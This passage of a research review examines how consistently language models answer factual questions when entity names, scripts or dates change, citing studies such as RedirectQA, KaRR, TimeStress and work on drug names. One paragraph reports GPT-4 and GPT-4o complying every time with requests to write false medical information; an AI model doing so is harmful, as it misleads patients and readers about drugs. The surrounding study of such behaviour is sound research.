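| Right under alias | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong under alias | 2,821 | 6,775 |

The outcome changed between the two names in 3,429 pairs, or 23.7%. If success under one name had been unrelated to success under the other, the outcome would have changed in about 50% of pairs, given how often the model was right under each. Success under the two names was therefore clearly related, but when the model was right under the canonical name, it was right under the alias only 60% of the time.

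### Which names change the outcome?

Across the 13 models, answers were most consistent for spelling variants and least consistent for alternative names and abbreviations, with common errors generally in between. Larger models tended to be more consistent than smaller ones of the same family, although not in every category, and no model was fully consistent. The researchers repeated the test with a second wording of each question, written by GPT-4o, and found much the same pattern.

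Exact counts by type are available for an earlier version of the dataset, which Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipediaリダイレクト情報を活用したエンティティベース質問応答データセットの構築*, tested on Pythia-12B alone. This version had 10,401 facts and 12,468 pairs, and answers had to match an accepted name exactly:

| Type of alias | Right under canonical name | Same outcome under both names | Alias right when canonical name right | Alias right when canonical name wrong |
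|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling variants | 42.6% | 90.0% | 84.2% | 5.8% |
| Common errors | 25.7% | 89.6% | 71.3% | 4.0% |
| Alternative names and abbreviations | 23.6% | 88.0% | 68.6% | 5.9% |
| All | 34.5% | 89.2% | 79.8% | 5.8% |

The share of pairs with the same outcome hardly differs between the types. The types differ clearly only among facts that the model got right under the canonical name, where spelling variants did almost 16 points better than alternative names and abbreviations. The result for common errors is less certain on this measure, because the model gave a right answer under the canonical name for only 181 common-error pairs. Their 71.3% has a standard error of about 3 points and could easily be no better than the figure for alternative names.

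Part of the gap between spelling variants and other aliases probably comes from the facts being asked about. For example, the spelling variant "1936-37 Wisconsin Badgers men's basketball team" differs from the canonical name only in the length of a dash and still contains the answer to a question about the team's sport, while a pseudonym rarely keeps such a clue.

The 68.6% also makes alternative names look a little worse than they are, because the pairs in which the canonical name succeeded include some lucky guesses that the model might not have repeated under any other name. The reverse comparison gives an idea of the size of this effect. When an alternative name or abbreviation succeeded, the canonical name also succeeded only 78% of the time.

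The mix of names also affects the overall result. In this version, where more than half of the pairs were spelling variants, the outcome changed in 10.8% of pairs, less than half the share in the later pilot with the same model.

Within the least consistent type, the 13 models had particular difficulty with initialisms such as "NYT" and did better with long names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization* suggests that long names may keep useful clues. For example, "Kevin James Kiermaier" contains all of the baseball player's usual name, Kevin Kiermaier. The 2025 paper draws the same conclusion about long names in its text, but its table shows the reverse, with 87% for short names and 63% for long ones, probably because the labels were swapped.

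### When the alias works better

Sometimes a model answers incorrectly when a question uses an entity's canonical name but correctly when it uses an alias. Pythia-12B answered that José García Castro played baseball, but gave the correct answer, soccer, when the question used his alias Pepillo II. It also answered that George Clanton was a boxer, but that Mirror Kisses, another of his stage names, was a singer.

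This happened in 608 pairs in the pilot and 471 in the 2025 test. In the 2025 test, the model gained about three right answers for every five it lost when the name was switched to an alternative name or abbreviation. Accuracy therefore fell only from 23.6% to 20.7%, even though the outcome changed in 12% of those pairs.

The researchers conclude that the name Wikipedia's editors prefer isn't always the one that works best for a model. This is plausible for people who are better known by a nickname. But a correct answer under an alias doesn't prove that the model had learned the fact. "Mirror Kisses" sounds like a musical act, so a model might well answer "singer" even if the name never appeared in its training data.

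Before RedirectQA, researchers had used aliases to get more facts out of models. *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023) prompts the model three times to complete the phrase "is also known as" after an entity's name, then queries it for the fact under each resulting name. Some of these names are nonsense, but the model can answer "Don't know" and mostly does so for them.

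### Averaging over names

Another approach is to combine a model's results under all of an entity's names into one score. In 2023, Dong, Xu and colleagues proposed such a score, the Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio (KaRR), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*. In their example, Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, gave William Shakespeare's job as playwright but answered boatman when he was called by his nickname, the Swan of Avon.

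KaRR uses probabilities rather than right and wrong answers. Let s be the subject, r the relation and o the correct object. P(o | s, r) is the probability that the model produces any accepted name for the object, such as "playwright" or "dramatist", averaged over different names for the subject and different wordings of the relation. The score compares this with two baselines:

KaRR = √[ P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) ]

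P(o | s) is the probability of the object when the text includes Shakespeare's name but no request for his occupation. P(o | r) is its average probability over requests for different subjects' occupations. If a model gives "playwright" a probability of 40% for Shakespeare's occupation, 2% after his name alone and 5% for people's occupations in general, the two ratios are 20 and 8, and KaRR is √160, or about 12.6. For a model that answers "playwright" for everyone, the second ratio is about 1, which makes KaRR less sensitive to default answers than plain accuracy.

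Dong and colleagues collected about 1.35 million names for 968,426 subjects, and 3,488 wordings for 600 relations. In their main experiments, they tested 10,691 facts and counted a fact as known if its KaRR exceeded a threshold. On a sample of 410 facts, KaRR agreed with human assessments of what models knew more closely (Kendall's τ = 0.43) than ParaRel's method did (τ = 0.22).

But averaging over names hides whether a model's answers agree across them. Suppose the two names for Shakespeare have equal weight. A model that gives "playwright" a probability of 78% for William Shakespeare and 2% for the Swan of Avon averages 40%, the same as a model that gives it 40% for both. If their baselines are also the same, both models get the same KaRR, although only the first gives "playwright" a lower probability when the nickname is used. The subjects also have only 1.4 names each on average, so for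 many facts the score mostly averages over wordings of the relation.

### Does it matter how common the name is?

A model might fail on an alias simply because that name was rare in its training text. To test this, *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization* counted mentions in the Pile, the training text of the Pythia and OpenSciRef models, and in a 10% sample of OLMo 2's training text. It used DBpedia Spotlight, a program that links names in a text to Wikipedia articles.

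They counted how often each entity is mentioned under any name (entity frequency) and how often it is mentioned under the exact name used in the question (surface frequency). If a question uses Pelé's birth name, "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", each mention of that name adds one to both counts, while a mention of "Pelé" adds one only to the entity frequency.

Among aliases, Pythia-12B's accuracy correlated with the logarithms of entity frequency (0.196) and surface frequency (0.146). These correlations don't show whether each frequency matters separately, because entities that are mentioned often also tend to be mentioned more under each name.

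A partial correlation addresses this. It first removes the part of accuracy and the part of entity frequency that a straight line can predict from surface frequency, and then correlates what is left. In effect, it asks whether a model does better on one of two equally common names if that name belongs to an entity with more mentions overall. With E for entity frequency, S for surface frequency and A for accuracy, the formula is:

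partial correlation = (r_EA − r_ES × r_SA) / √[(1 − r_ES²)(1 − r_SA²)]

The published results imply that r_ES, the correlation between the two counts, is about 0.46 for aliases in the Pile. The formula then gives (0.196 − 0.46 × 0.146) / 0.88, or about 0.15, so controlling for the name's own frequency reduces the correlation with entity frequency by only about a quarter.

The table shows the partial correlations for six of the ten models in this analysis. Each count is controlled for the other:

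| Model | Canonical names: entity frequency | Canonical names: surface frequency | Aliases: entity frequency | Aliases: surface frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0.148 | −0.009 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OpenSciRef 1.7B | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.182 | −0.069 | 0.125 | 0.084 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.127 | −0.010 | 0.120 | 0.106 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.106 | 0.111 |
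| OLMo 2 32B | 0.113 | −0.032 | 0.065 | 0.114 |

Entity frequency kept a positive partial correlation in all ten models, for both canonical names and aliases, after controlling for the frequency of the name in the question. This held even when the researchers kept only aliases with more than ten mentions. If a model learned facts separately under each name, mentions under other names shouldn't help after this control. The researchers conclude that what a model learns under one name is partly available under others.

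For canonical names, surface frequency seems to add almost nothing beyond entity frequency. This may be because the two counts are so similar for these names. The published values for Pythia-12B imply a correlation of about 0.83 between them, which leaves little for surface frequency to explain separately. The frequency of a canonical name may still matter.

The OLMo 2 results for aliases don't support the idea that larger models depend less on the particular name. As the models get larger, the partial correlation with entity frequency falls from 0.125 to 0.065, while the one with surface frequency rises from 0.084 to 0.114. In the largest model, how common the alias is matters more than how common the entity is. Pythia shows no such trend, so this may be specific to OLMo 2.

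All these correlations are small. Those for entity frequency range from about 0.06 to 0.20 across the models and groups of names, and even a partial correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the remaining variance in accuracy. One reason is that each name's accuracy score is coarse. It averages the results for two wordings of one question, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

The analysis also covers only about 14% of the names in the dataset, because the researchers had to exclude those that the linking program never found. The program's errors may favour entity frequency, because if it misses many mentions of a rare alias, the count for the whole entity may partly make up for them. The aliases include spelling variants, for which a model could benefit from the similar letters without recognising two distinct names.

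Gottesman and colleagues counted more precisely how often a subject and answer appeared together in their small models' training text, and their results suggest that naming can't fully explain which facts a model learns. When the two appeared together only 1 to 10 times, the text named both explicitly at every training step that mentioned them, whether or not the model learned the fact.

### Does the model know that the names belong together?

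The RedirectQA study asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names referred to the same entity, using yes-or-no questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" For each true pair of names, the study created two false pairs by changing a random character in one name or substituting a similar entity.

The model answered "yes" to 33% of the true pairs and to 29% of the false ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true and false pairs, was 52.2%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. It accepted 39% of the true alternative names and abbreviations but only 31% of the spelling variants and 21% of the common errors. In the question-answering results, by contrast, spelling variants were the most consistent. The model seems able to give the same birthplace for "J M Coetzee" and "J. M. Coetzee" without confirming that they are the same person.

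The test has two weaknesses, however. Pythia has not been trained to answer questions, so its answers may reflect a tendency to answer "no" more than the facts it has learned. Some of the pairs labelled false may also be true, because changing another letter in a misspelling of "Stan Coveleski" produces another misspelling of the same name.

Larger models do much better with drug names, but their answers still aren't fully consistent. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, replaced generic names with brand names in questions from two medical exam benchmarks, and physicians checked that the questions still made sense. Accuracy fell by 4% on average after the swap, and Llama 3 70B dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. In a separate multiple-choice test, however, the larger models matched brand and generic names correctly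 more than 97% of the time.

Brand names were rarer than generic ones in the public training collections that Gallifant and colleagues searched, so the drop in accuracy fits the idea that models handle less common names less well. They also suspect that models had memorised some of the exam questions. About 99% of the test questions in the MedQA benchmark overlapped with a public training collection, compared with 34% in the MedMCQA benchmark. But accuracy fell more on MedMCQA, so disrupted recall of the original wording can't fully explain the drop. Many of the questions also require medical reasoning, not just recall of a single fact.

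Models can also treat two names as different entities even when they can match them. *When helpfulness backfires* (2025) tested models that could match generic and brand drug names almost perfectly. When asked to write false medical information that treated a drug's two names as different drugs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied all 50 times, while Llama 3 70B refused 21 times. This compliance may reflect a tendency to do what users ask more than a failure to connect the names.

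Models often don't know that two names refer to the same obscure entity. *FishNet++* (2025) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that handles text and images, could translate between the common and scientific names of 35,133 marine species. It succeeded 3.6% of the time in each direction, compared with 40% on a standard set of bird species. These figures aren't comparable with Pythia's, because producing a name is harder than confirming one, but they suggest that a model's knowledge of aliases depends heavily on the subject.

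By contrast, in *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), three newer models reliably connected slightly misspelled names of public figures with the right person. Even the third with the fewest page views were highly recognisable, so the result doesn't extend to long-tail entities. The result also concerns only recognition, and the drug-name results show that a model can recognise a name and still answer differently. No published test like RedirectQA seems to cover models newer than Qwen3, and RedirectQA is limited to English. As of 2025, no multilingual test was known to have examined aliases of the subject, according to *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025).

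## What happens with ambiguous abbreviations and names from other languages?

An alias can fail for three reasons. The model may not link the name to the entity, for example if it has learned facts about Stevie Wonder but doesn't connect them with his birth name, Stevland Hardaway Judkins. The name may also refer to something else, like "ABC", which broadcasters in the United States and Australia both use. Or the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens before the model processes it, may split the name into pieces that carry little information on their own. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "Tokyo" into "To" and "Kyo". Since "To" has other uses, the model can only recognise the city by combining the pieces.

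The initialisms that were difficult for models in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, such as "NYT", are often ambiguous and also look quite unlike the full name. Accuracy alone doesn't show which of these explains the difficulty.

### Names with two readings

Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models from 2024 or earlier on 49 ambiguous names. Each name refers to a company and also to an animal, a fruit, a mythical figure, a person, a place or an abstract idea. The researchers first checked that every model could describe both meanings when the prompt gave the type, as in "fruit Apple" and "company Apple".

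They then asked for a property that should fit only one reading, such as a founding year for a company or a date of birth for a person. One version of the prompt gave only the name, as in "Provide the founding year of Apple", and the other added the type, as in "company Apple". They scored which reading the model adopted and ignored whether the fact was right. For example, when Gemma declined to give Boeing's date of birth because it couldn't access information about individuals, they counted the reply as correct, since the model had treated Boeing as a person.

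To find each model's preferred reading, they gave it all the names in a category and asked it to group them by what they had in common. All six models read the animals and fruits as animals and fruits, but they read the people and places as companies. Their preferences for mythical figures and abstract ideas varied. The table shows how often each model adopted the reading that the question required:

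| Model | Preferred reading, name alone | Preferred reading, type added | Other reading, name alone | Other reading, type added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 88% | 96% | 63% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 78% | 100% | 63% | 88% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 78% | 100% | 76% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88% | 100% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88% | 98% | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 100% | 84% | 90% |

On average, the models interpreted the name correctly 80% of the time when given the name alone and 92% when the prompt also gave its type. The paper reports the second figure as 90.5%, but its results for the six models average 92%. With only 49 names, a single name changes a model's score by about 2 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

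Questions about the founding year were easier. Averaged over the individual names, the models interpreted the name as the company in about 94% of cases without the word "company" and 98% with it. For the other properties, stating the type made a bigger difference, raising the share from about 67% to 90%.

Some of these other questions have more than one reading. Both the animal and the car called Jaguar have a speed, for example. None of the six models took "Jaguar" to mean the animal when the prompt asked for its speed, but all six did once the prompt said "animal". When asked for the colour of Apple, Llama 3 gave silver and space grey, which are sensible answers about the company's products. Sedova and colleagues count such replies as failures, although they acknowledge that some properties may be ambiguous.

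Boeing is a different case, because a question about a date of birth clearly refers to a person. None of the models interpreted Boeing as a person when the question gave only the name, and only two did when the prompt called Boeing a person. Mixtral replied that Boeing was a corporation. The researchers confirmed with unambiguous prompts that the models had information about the people in the test, so the errors came from failing to link the bare surname to the person.

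Adding the type didn't always help. All six models treated "Disney" as a person when asked for a date of birth, but only three did when the prompt used "a person Disney", perhaps because the phrase is unnatural. Changing capital letters, punctuation and spacing made no significant difference in any of the tests.

### Why models prefer one reading

Sedova and colleagues suggest that a model tends to interpret an ambiguous name in the sense that appeared more often in its training data, and they estimate that frequency from nine years of Wikipedia page views. The Boeing company's page had 10.8 million views and its founder's had 0.7 million. The page for the designer Versace had 22.2 million and the fashion company's had 7.1 million, and all six models treated the name as a person's when asked for a date of birth.

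They report a strong correlation with popularity but give no coefficient. Their data on individual names allow a simple check, using the 47 names with page views for both readings. When a question required the non-company reading and gave only the name, the models adopted that reading about 80% of the time for the 29 names where it is more popular, but only about 48% of the time for the 18 names where the company reading is more popular.

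Models do not always choose the more popular entity. No model chose the animal Jaguar, although it is more popular than the car company. When asked for an area in square metres, every model chose the town of Hershey over the more popular chocolate company. The property in the question therefore matters as well as popularity.

The grouping task may also measure some preferences incorrectly. For example, a list that contains Fig and Mango suggests that Apple is a fruit too, although the company's page has almost four times as many views as the fruit's.

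Ambiguity doesn't explain all the inconsistency in this study, because the models also contradicted themselves on questions with a single reading. The researchers turned each model's answers into yes-or-no questions that named the type, and asked the model to confirm them. Mistral did not confirm all of its own answers for more than 30% of the preferred readings and 60% of the others. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on 5 December 1901, then gave that same date as the correct one.

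A search found no repeat of this test with models from 2025 or 2026.

### Translating the whole question

Names from other languages also raise a problem, because many tests change the language of the question along with the name. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (Fierro and Søgaard, 2022) introduced an early example, mParaRel, which translates ParaRel's templates into 45 other languages. The translations came from five systems, and the entities' names came from Wikidata. Native speakers reviewed half of the templates in 11 languages. They judged 16% of those wrong on average and corrected another 20%.

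mParaRel measures agreement between wordings within one language, so the entity's name stays the same. The two models, mBERT and XLM-R, both averaged 43% agreement across languages, with higher scores in English. These are results for mBERT in three languages:

| Language | Agreement | Accuracy | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% | 35% | 28% |
| Chinese | 51% | 27% | 20% |
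| Japanese | 52% | 15% | 10% |

Agreement is almost the same in all three languages, but in Japanese about four fifths of it comes from matching wrong answers. Fierro and Søgaard found that the model often repeated one frequent but wrong word. Removing the full stop at the end of each sentence raised agreement by 5 points in Chinese and lowered it by 3 points in Japanese.

Both models are now old, and a search found no mParaRel scores for current chat models. Testing newer models also wouldn't fix a weakness in the method, which is that inserting names into a translated template can produce ungrammatical sentences. In Russian, for instance, "was born" needs a feminine verb form for the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya, but a fixed template uses the masculine for everyone.

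*Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* tested how much this matters for Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. The study compared templates from mLAMA, a translated version of LAMA, with whole sentences translated from English by Google Translate. For each fact, the model had to rank the correct object above up to 50 wrong ones. With the whole sentences, accuracy rose from 58% to 67% in Czech, from 51% to 59% in Russian and from 55% to 79% in Indonesian, but hardly changed in Spanish or Croatian.

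Some templates contained mistranslations that changed the question. The Czech template for a country's capital used "kapitál", which means capital in the financial sense. Replacing it with the correct term, "hlavní město", raised accuracy from 52% to 89%, so the low score was due much more to the mistranslation than to missing knowledge of capital cities.

Russian Wikidata puts the surname first, as in "Tolstoi, Lev Nikolaevich", which sounds bureaucratic, while Google Translate usually chose the more natural order. The natural order was associated with a gain of only 1 to 6 points, depending on the relation. Keeping the English titles of books and films had no consistent effect. Accepting aliases of the correct object raised all the scores, but Google's translations still scored higher than the templates.

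They conclude that fluency mattered more than the choice of name. This is plausible, but they did not test every alias of each subject, and the names usually changed together with the rest of the sentence. Google Translate also added clarifications, such as that "The Pianist" was a film. Part of the gain may therefore have come from removing ambiguity, which the word "company" also did for Sedova and colleagues.

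Chinese was an exception to the finding about names. Most of the gain in Chinese came from keeping a name in Latin letters or adding the Latin spelling in brackets. But accuracy rose only from 2%, about what random choice among 51 candidates would give, to 6%.

### Changing only the name

Ai and colleagues tested the effect of the name alone by keeping the sentence in English and replacing only its subject. In "Paris is the capital of ___", they wrote "Paris" in one of 52 languages, such as Arabic or Tamil, then compared the model's top five answers with those for the original sentence. Names in non-Latin scripts changed the answers more than names in Latin script. In XLM-R and Llama 3, script mattered more than language family or geography. The models mT0 and mT5 were less sensitive to all three factors.

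This measure does not account for whether the answers are right. An English sentence with one Arabic word is also unusual, so mixing scripts may itself disrupt a model's answers.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, made the opposite change. They asked 12 models about 2,619 facts in 17 languages, and kept each question in its own language while replacing the subject's name with the English one. In another version, they added the English name in brackets after the original. Their consistency score for two languages is the number of facts a model gets right in both, divided by the number it gets right in at least one:

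| Model | Accuracy: original / English / both names | Consistency: original / English / both names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% / 75% / 76% | 78% / 81% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% / 75% / 76% | 74% / 80% / 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% / 68% / 69% | 67% / 71% / 73% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43% / 54% / 56% | 39% / 52% / 55% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 27% / 28% / 31% | 27% / 24% / 28% |

The largest gain was in OLMo 2 13B, whose training text is mostly English. It seems to have learned many facts that it could not recall when given a name in another language, although a familiar name can also make the answer easier to guess. In every model, giving both names worked better than replacing the original.

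Llama 3.1 8B could translate the subject or object in at least one direction for 99% of the combinations of fact and language pair, but it answered correctly in both languages for only 60%. Liu and colleagues suggest that consistent answers require other abilities besides translating names, such as representing the relation and retrieving the fact.

The newest study tests recognition of names more directly. Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, gave models two names and asked whether they belonged to the same person. They used 601 people with two names each, such as a usual name and a birth name, and wrote both in either Latin letters or Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. For each person, they also made a false pair with the name of someone else, nearly always of the same occupation. The results below are for questions in English:

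| Model | True pairs accepted: Latin | True pairs accepted: Devanagari | False pairs rejected: Latin | False pairs rejected: Devanagari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 97% | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 48% | 94% | 85% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 68% | 28% | 99% | 100% |
| Sarvam-M 24B | 88% | 83% | 97% | 97% |

All five models did worse in Devanagari. Qwen and Mistral rejected many more true pairs, while Gemma accepted more false ones. Sarvam-M, which its developers adapted for Indian languages, had the smallest drop in performance.

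Qwen may have the relevant information even when it answers "no". In a smaller test with names in Malayalam script and questions in Malayalam, it accepted only 5% of the true pairs, but a randomly chosen true pair had a higher score for "yes" than a randomly chosen false pair about 93% of the time. In Marathi, adding a constant to all the scores raised balanced accuracy from 53% to 88%. Much of the failure therefore came from the position of the model's threshold between "yes" and "no".

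This doesn't prove that Qwen knew who the people were. A simple program that compared only the spelling of the names scored 93% on the same Marathi test. When Gopal and colleagues chose false pairs with more similar names, the program's score fell to 80%, while a classifier that used Qwen's internal activity scored 91%. Qwen seems to have had some information beyond the similarity of the names, but this information could include how familiar each name was.

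The test also covers only judgments of identity. Like Pythia on RedirectQA, a model that rejects a pair might still answer factual questions consistently.

### Do long strings of tokens cause the failures?

Qwen's tokenizer splits the Devanagari names into 16.5 tokens on average, about three times as many as the Latin ones. This does not seem to be the main cause of the errors. Gopal and colleagues converted the names into Latin letters with five automatic methods, which cut the average to between 8 and 10 tokens, but Qwen's performance did not reliably improve.

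The automatic methods reproduced the usual Latin spelling for fewer than 5% of the names. When the researchers used the usual spelling instead, Qwen did as well as it normally did with Latin names. A familiar spelling therefore seems to matter more than a short one. Tokenisation could still have an effect, since a familiar spelling also produces familiar tokens.

Ai and colleagues compared XLM-R, which has a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, with XLM-V, a similar model with 900,000. The larger vocabulary improved consistency only slightly. A language's improvement was also unrelated to how much shorter its names became in tokens (rank correlation 0.06), but this was a weak test because many languages' names had nearly the same number of tokens in both models. Training models to match words across languages improved consistency much more, especially for non-Latin scripts.

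The results on transliteration are mixed. According to the main text, writing Arabic and Bengali names in Latin letters did not improve consistency, but according to the appendix, it helped the two models that had no special training to match words.

Models sometimes do worse with Latin letters. *Script Gap* (2025) gave five models the same health messages in Indian languages, once in the native script and once in Latin letters. Scores were 5.4 points lower on average with Latin letters. The test changed whole messages rather than just names, but it also suggests that models do best with a text's usual spelling.

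### Missing knowledge or an unclear question?

Researchers can often find the cause of a failure by changing one part of the question and asking again. If the answer becomes correct when they add the entity's type, as in "animal Jaguar", the original question was unclear. A model that answers once about the car and once about the animal has not contradicted itself, so the scoring should accept both readings or exclude the question.

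If stating the entity's type doesn't help but using a better-known name does, the model probably knows the fact but failed to recall it from the less familiar name. Examples include Boeing's date of birth and many of the facts that OLMo 2 13B recalled only with an English name. The model more likely doesn't know the fact if it fails to answer a fluent, unambiguous question under every common name and spelling, including the English one.

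## Why do answers about officeholders and team members change with the wording?

A question can also be unclear about time. An office such as prime minister has one holder at a time but many over the years, and most footballers play for several clubs over their careers. If the question gives no date, it can match several answers that were correct at different times, and a change of wording may switch a model from one to another. Pairwise agreement can then be low even when the model has learned every correct answer, as with Greece's neighbours.

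Training text can contain different answers to the same question. *LLMs as Repositories of Factual Knowledge* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2026; first released in January 2025) describes a model's sources as snapshots from different times and media. For example, an article from 2010 names Real Madrid as Cristiano Ronaldo's club, while one from 2020 names Juventus. Mousavi and colleagues tested 24 models on time-sensitive questions and measured both accuracy and consistency when the prompt changed. To make answers more stable, they propose further training that gives the model a structured representation of each entity.

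### Which rewordings keep the meaning?

The correct answer to "Which club did Cristiano Ronaldo play for in 2010?" is Real Madrid. Some rewordings leave that answer unchanged and others don't:

| Rewording | Correct answer | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| In 2010, which club did Ronaldo play for? | Real Madrid | Yes |
| Which club did Ronaldo play for ten years ago? | Real Madrid, if someone asks in 2020 | Only in 2020 |
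| Which team did Ronaldo play for in 2010? | Real Madrid or Portugal | Not quite |
| Which club did Ronaldo play for? | Any of his clubs | No |
| Which club does Ronaldo play for? | His club when someone asks | No |

ParaRel's paraphrases include changes of tense. These do not affect the answer for a place of death, which never changes, but they can for a player's club, because "plays for" refers to the current club and "played for" covers the whole career. A test that treats the two as paraphrases will count a model as inconsistent if it correctly gives a different club for each.

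Even a question that specifies a year can be ambiguous. The United Kingdom had three prime ministers in 2022, so a question about who was prime minister that year needs a month or a day.

### Four kinds of error

A model may give an outdated answer, such as a president who has left office, or switch between outdated and current answers. This is an error if the question specifies the date, but not necessarily if it doesn't.

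Some models ignore the date in a question. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, asked Mistral 7B who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992. It correctly answered Nawaz Sharif, but gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010. This consistency is an error because the correct answer depends on the year.

Finally, a model can invent an answer that was never correct. Wallat and colleagues show what one model answered about the Italian footballer Bernardo Corradi:

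| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Bernardo Corradi played for which team in 2006? | Fiorentina |
| Bernardo Corradi played for which team 17 years ago? | Inter Milan |
| In 2006, Bernardo Corradi played for which team? | No answer |
| Bernardo Corradi played for which team? | Italian national team |
| When did Bernardo Corradi play for Fiorentina? | He never did |

Corradi played for Parma and then Manchester City in 2006, so the answer "Fiorentina" is wrong for any part of that year. The first three questions mean the same thing if the current year is 2023, so the replies to them are inconsistent. The fourth question has no date, and Corradi did play for Italy, so the reply to it doesn't contradict the others. The last reply is correct but contradicts the first.

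### Early tests of time-sensitive facts

TempLAMA, which Dhingra and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds dates to LAMA's fill-in-the-blank format. It has about 50,000 items from Wikidata, each with a year from 2010 to 2020. The wording stays the same while the year changes, so the test shows whether a model changes its answer when it should. Paraphrase tests instead measure whether the answer stays the same when only the wording changes.

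Dhingra and colleagues describe a problem they call averaging, in which a model trained on undated texts from different years may spread probability across the answers that were correct in those years, without giving any of them a high probability. The top answers may then be so close in probability that a change in wording changes which one ranks first, as with the official languages of Mauritius.

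Bajpai, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Factuality Probing for Large Language Models*, took a different approach with a task called TeCFaP. They asked what came immediately before or after something else, as in "Hybrid Theory was released by Linkin Park just before ___", where the expected answer is the album Meteora. The data cover 66 pairs of a subject and a relation, with eight paraphrases in each direction. These are the results for three of the six models, without solved examples:

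| Model | Accuracy | Agreement | Accuracy when all paraphrases had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 3.6% | 64.9% | 1.5% |
| Falcon 7B | 3.0% | 41.5% | 1.1% |
| LLaMA 13B | 1.1% | 15.7% | 0.2% |

The accuracy score gives partial credit for matching words, so it overstates how often the models were right. When GPT-J gave the same answer to different wordings, that answer was nearly always wrong. TeCFaP also tests recall of officeholders only indirectly, because a model could correctly name who held an office in a given year and still fail to name the next holder. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

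### Changing how the question gives the date

Wallat and colleagues tested six models on 3,000 questions that ended with a year. The questions came from a collection based on the New York Times archive from 1987 to 2007. They moved the year to the front of the question, replaced it with a phrase such as "17 years ago", or removed it. For the last two changes, they counted the questions a model answered correctly both before and after the change:

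| Model | Right, year at end | Right, year at front | Right with year and with relative date | Right with year and with no date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 28% | 13% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35% | 36% | 25% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 30% | 30% | 18% | 15% |
| Jamba 1.5 | 39% | 40% | 27% | 23% |
| Command R+ | 40% | 41% | 27% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 43% | 44% | 31% | 23% |

Moving the year hardly changed accuracy. But individual answers can change with little effect on the total, as they did for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. Wallat and colleagues don't report how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

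Relative dates caused more errors. Between 28% and 50% of the answers that were right with a year were wrong with a relative date. The researchers calculated the number of years from each model's own answer about the current year, so a wrong answer there should not have mattered. The models could also calculate which year was five years ago, but they apparently failed to combine this step with recalling the fact.

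In every model, more than half of the correct answers stayed correct when the year was removed from the question. Many news questions have only one possible answer even without a year, so this doesn't mean the models ignored dates. For example, one question in the collection is what Ankara's official aid bill was for in 1997, and a model that recognises the event can answer it without the year. The answers to questions about officeholders usually depend much more on the year.

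The researchers also shifted the year by one, five or ten years and checked whether the model still gave the original answer. It did so less often, so the year had some effect. GPT-4's accuracy, for instance, fell from 43% to 17% with a five-year shift. The results for the one-year and ten-year shifts are identical for five of the six models, which suggests a copying error in the table.

### Can models tell the right period from the wrong one?

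Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) tested dates more systematically in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. Their dataset, TimeStress, contains 2,003 facts about well-known entities, such as Barack Obama's presidency from 2009 to 2017. They kept only facts that held for more than three years, in a single period that ended before 2021, so Ronaldo's two separate spells at Manchester United would be excluded.

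The test measures how probable the correct name is when the question contains different dates. For example, a model passes a comparison if "Barack Obama" is more probable after "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" than after the same question about 1998. The test pairs each fact with many right and wrong dates, given as a year, a month or an exact day.

The five most robust of the 18 models won between 72% and 83% of their comparisons. But the best of them, Gemma 2 27B, won every comparison for only 6% of facts, or about 10% when dates were given only as years. Most of the other models did so for less than 2% of facts.

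The figures are low partly because the standard is strict. Each fact involves hundreds of comparisons, and a model with an independent 99% chance of getting each one right would get 300 out of 300 right only 5% of the time. In practice the errors are not independent, but a few are enough for a fact to fail even when the model gets nearly all of its comparisons right.

More worrying are the errors far from the correct period. Ammar Khodja and colleagues looked at facts on which a model won at least 95% of comparisons, and measured how far the wrongly preferred years were from the middle of the period:

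| Distance, in lengths of the period | Plain text | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 28% | 34% |
| At least 2 | 13% | 19% |
| At least 3 | 9% | 12% |
| At least 4 | 5% | 7% |

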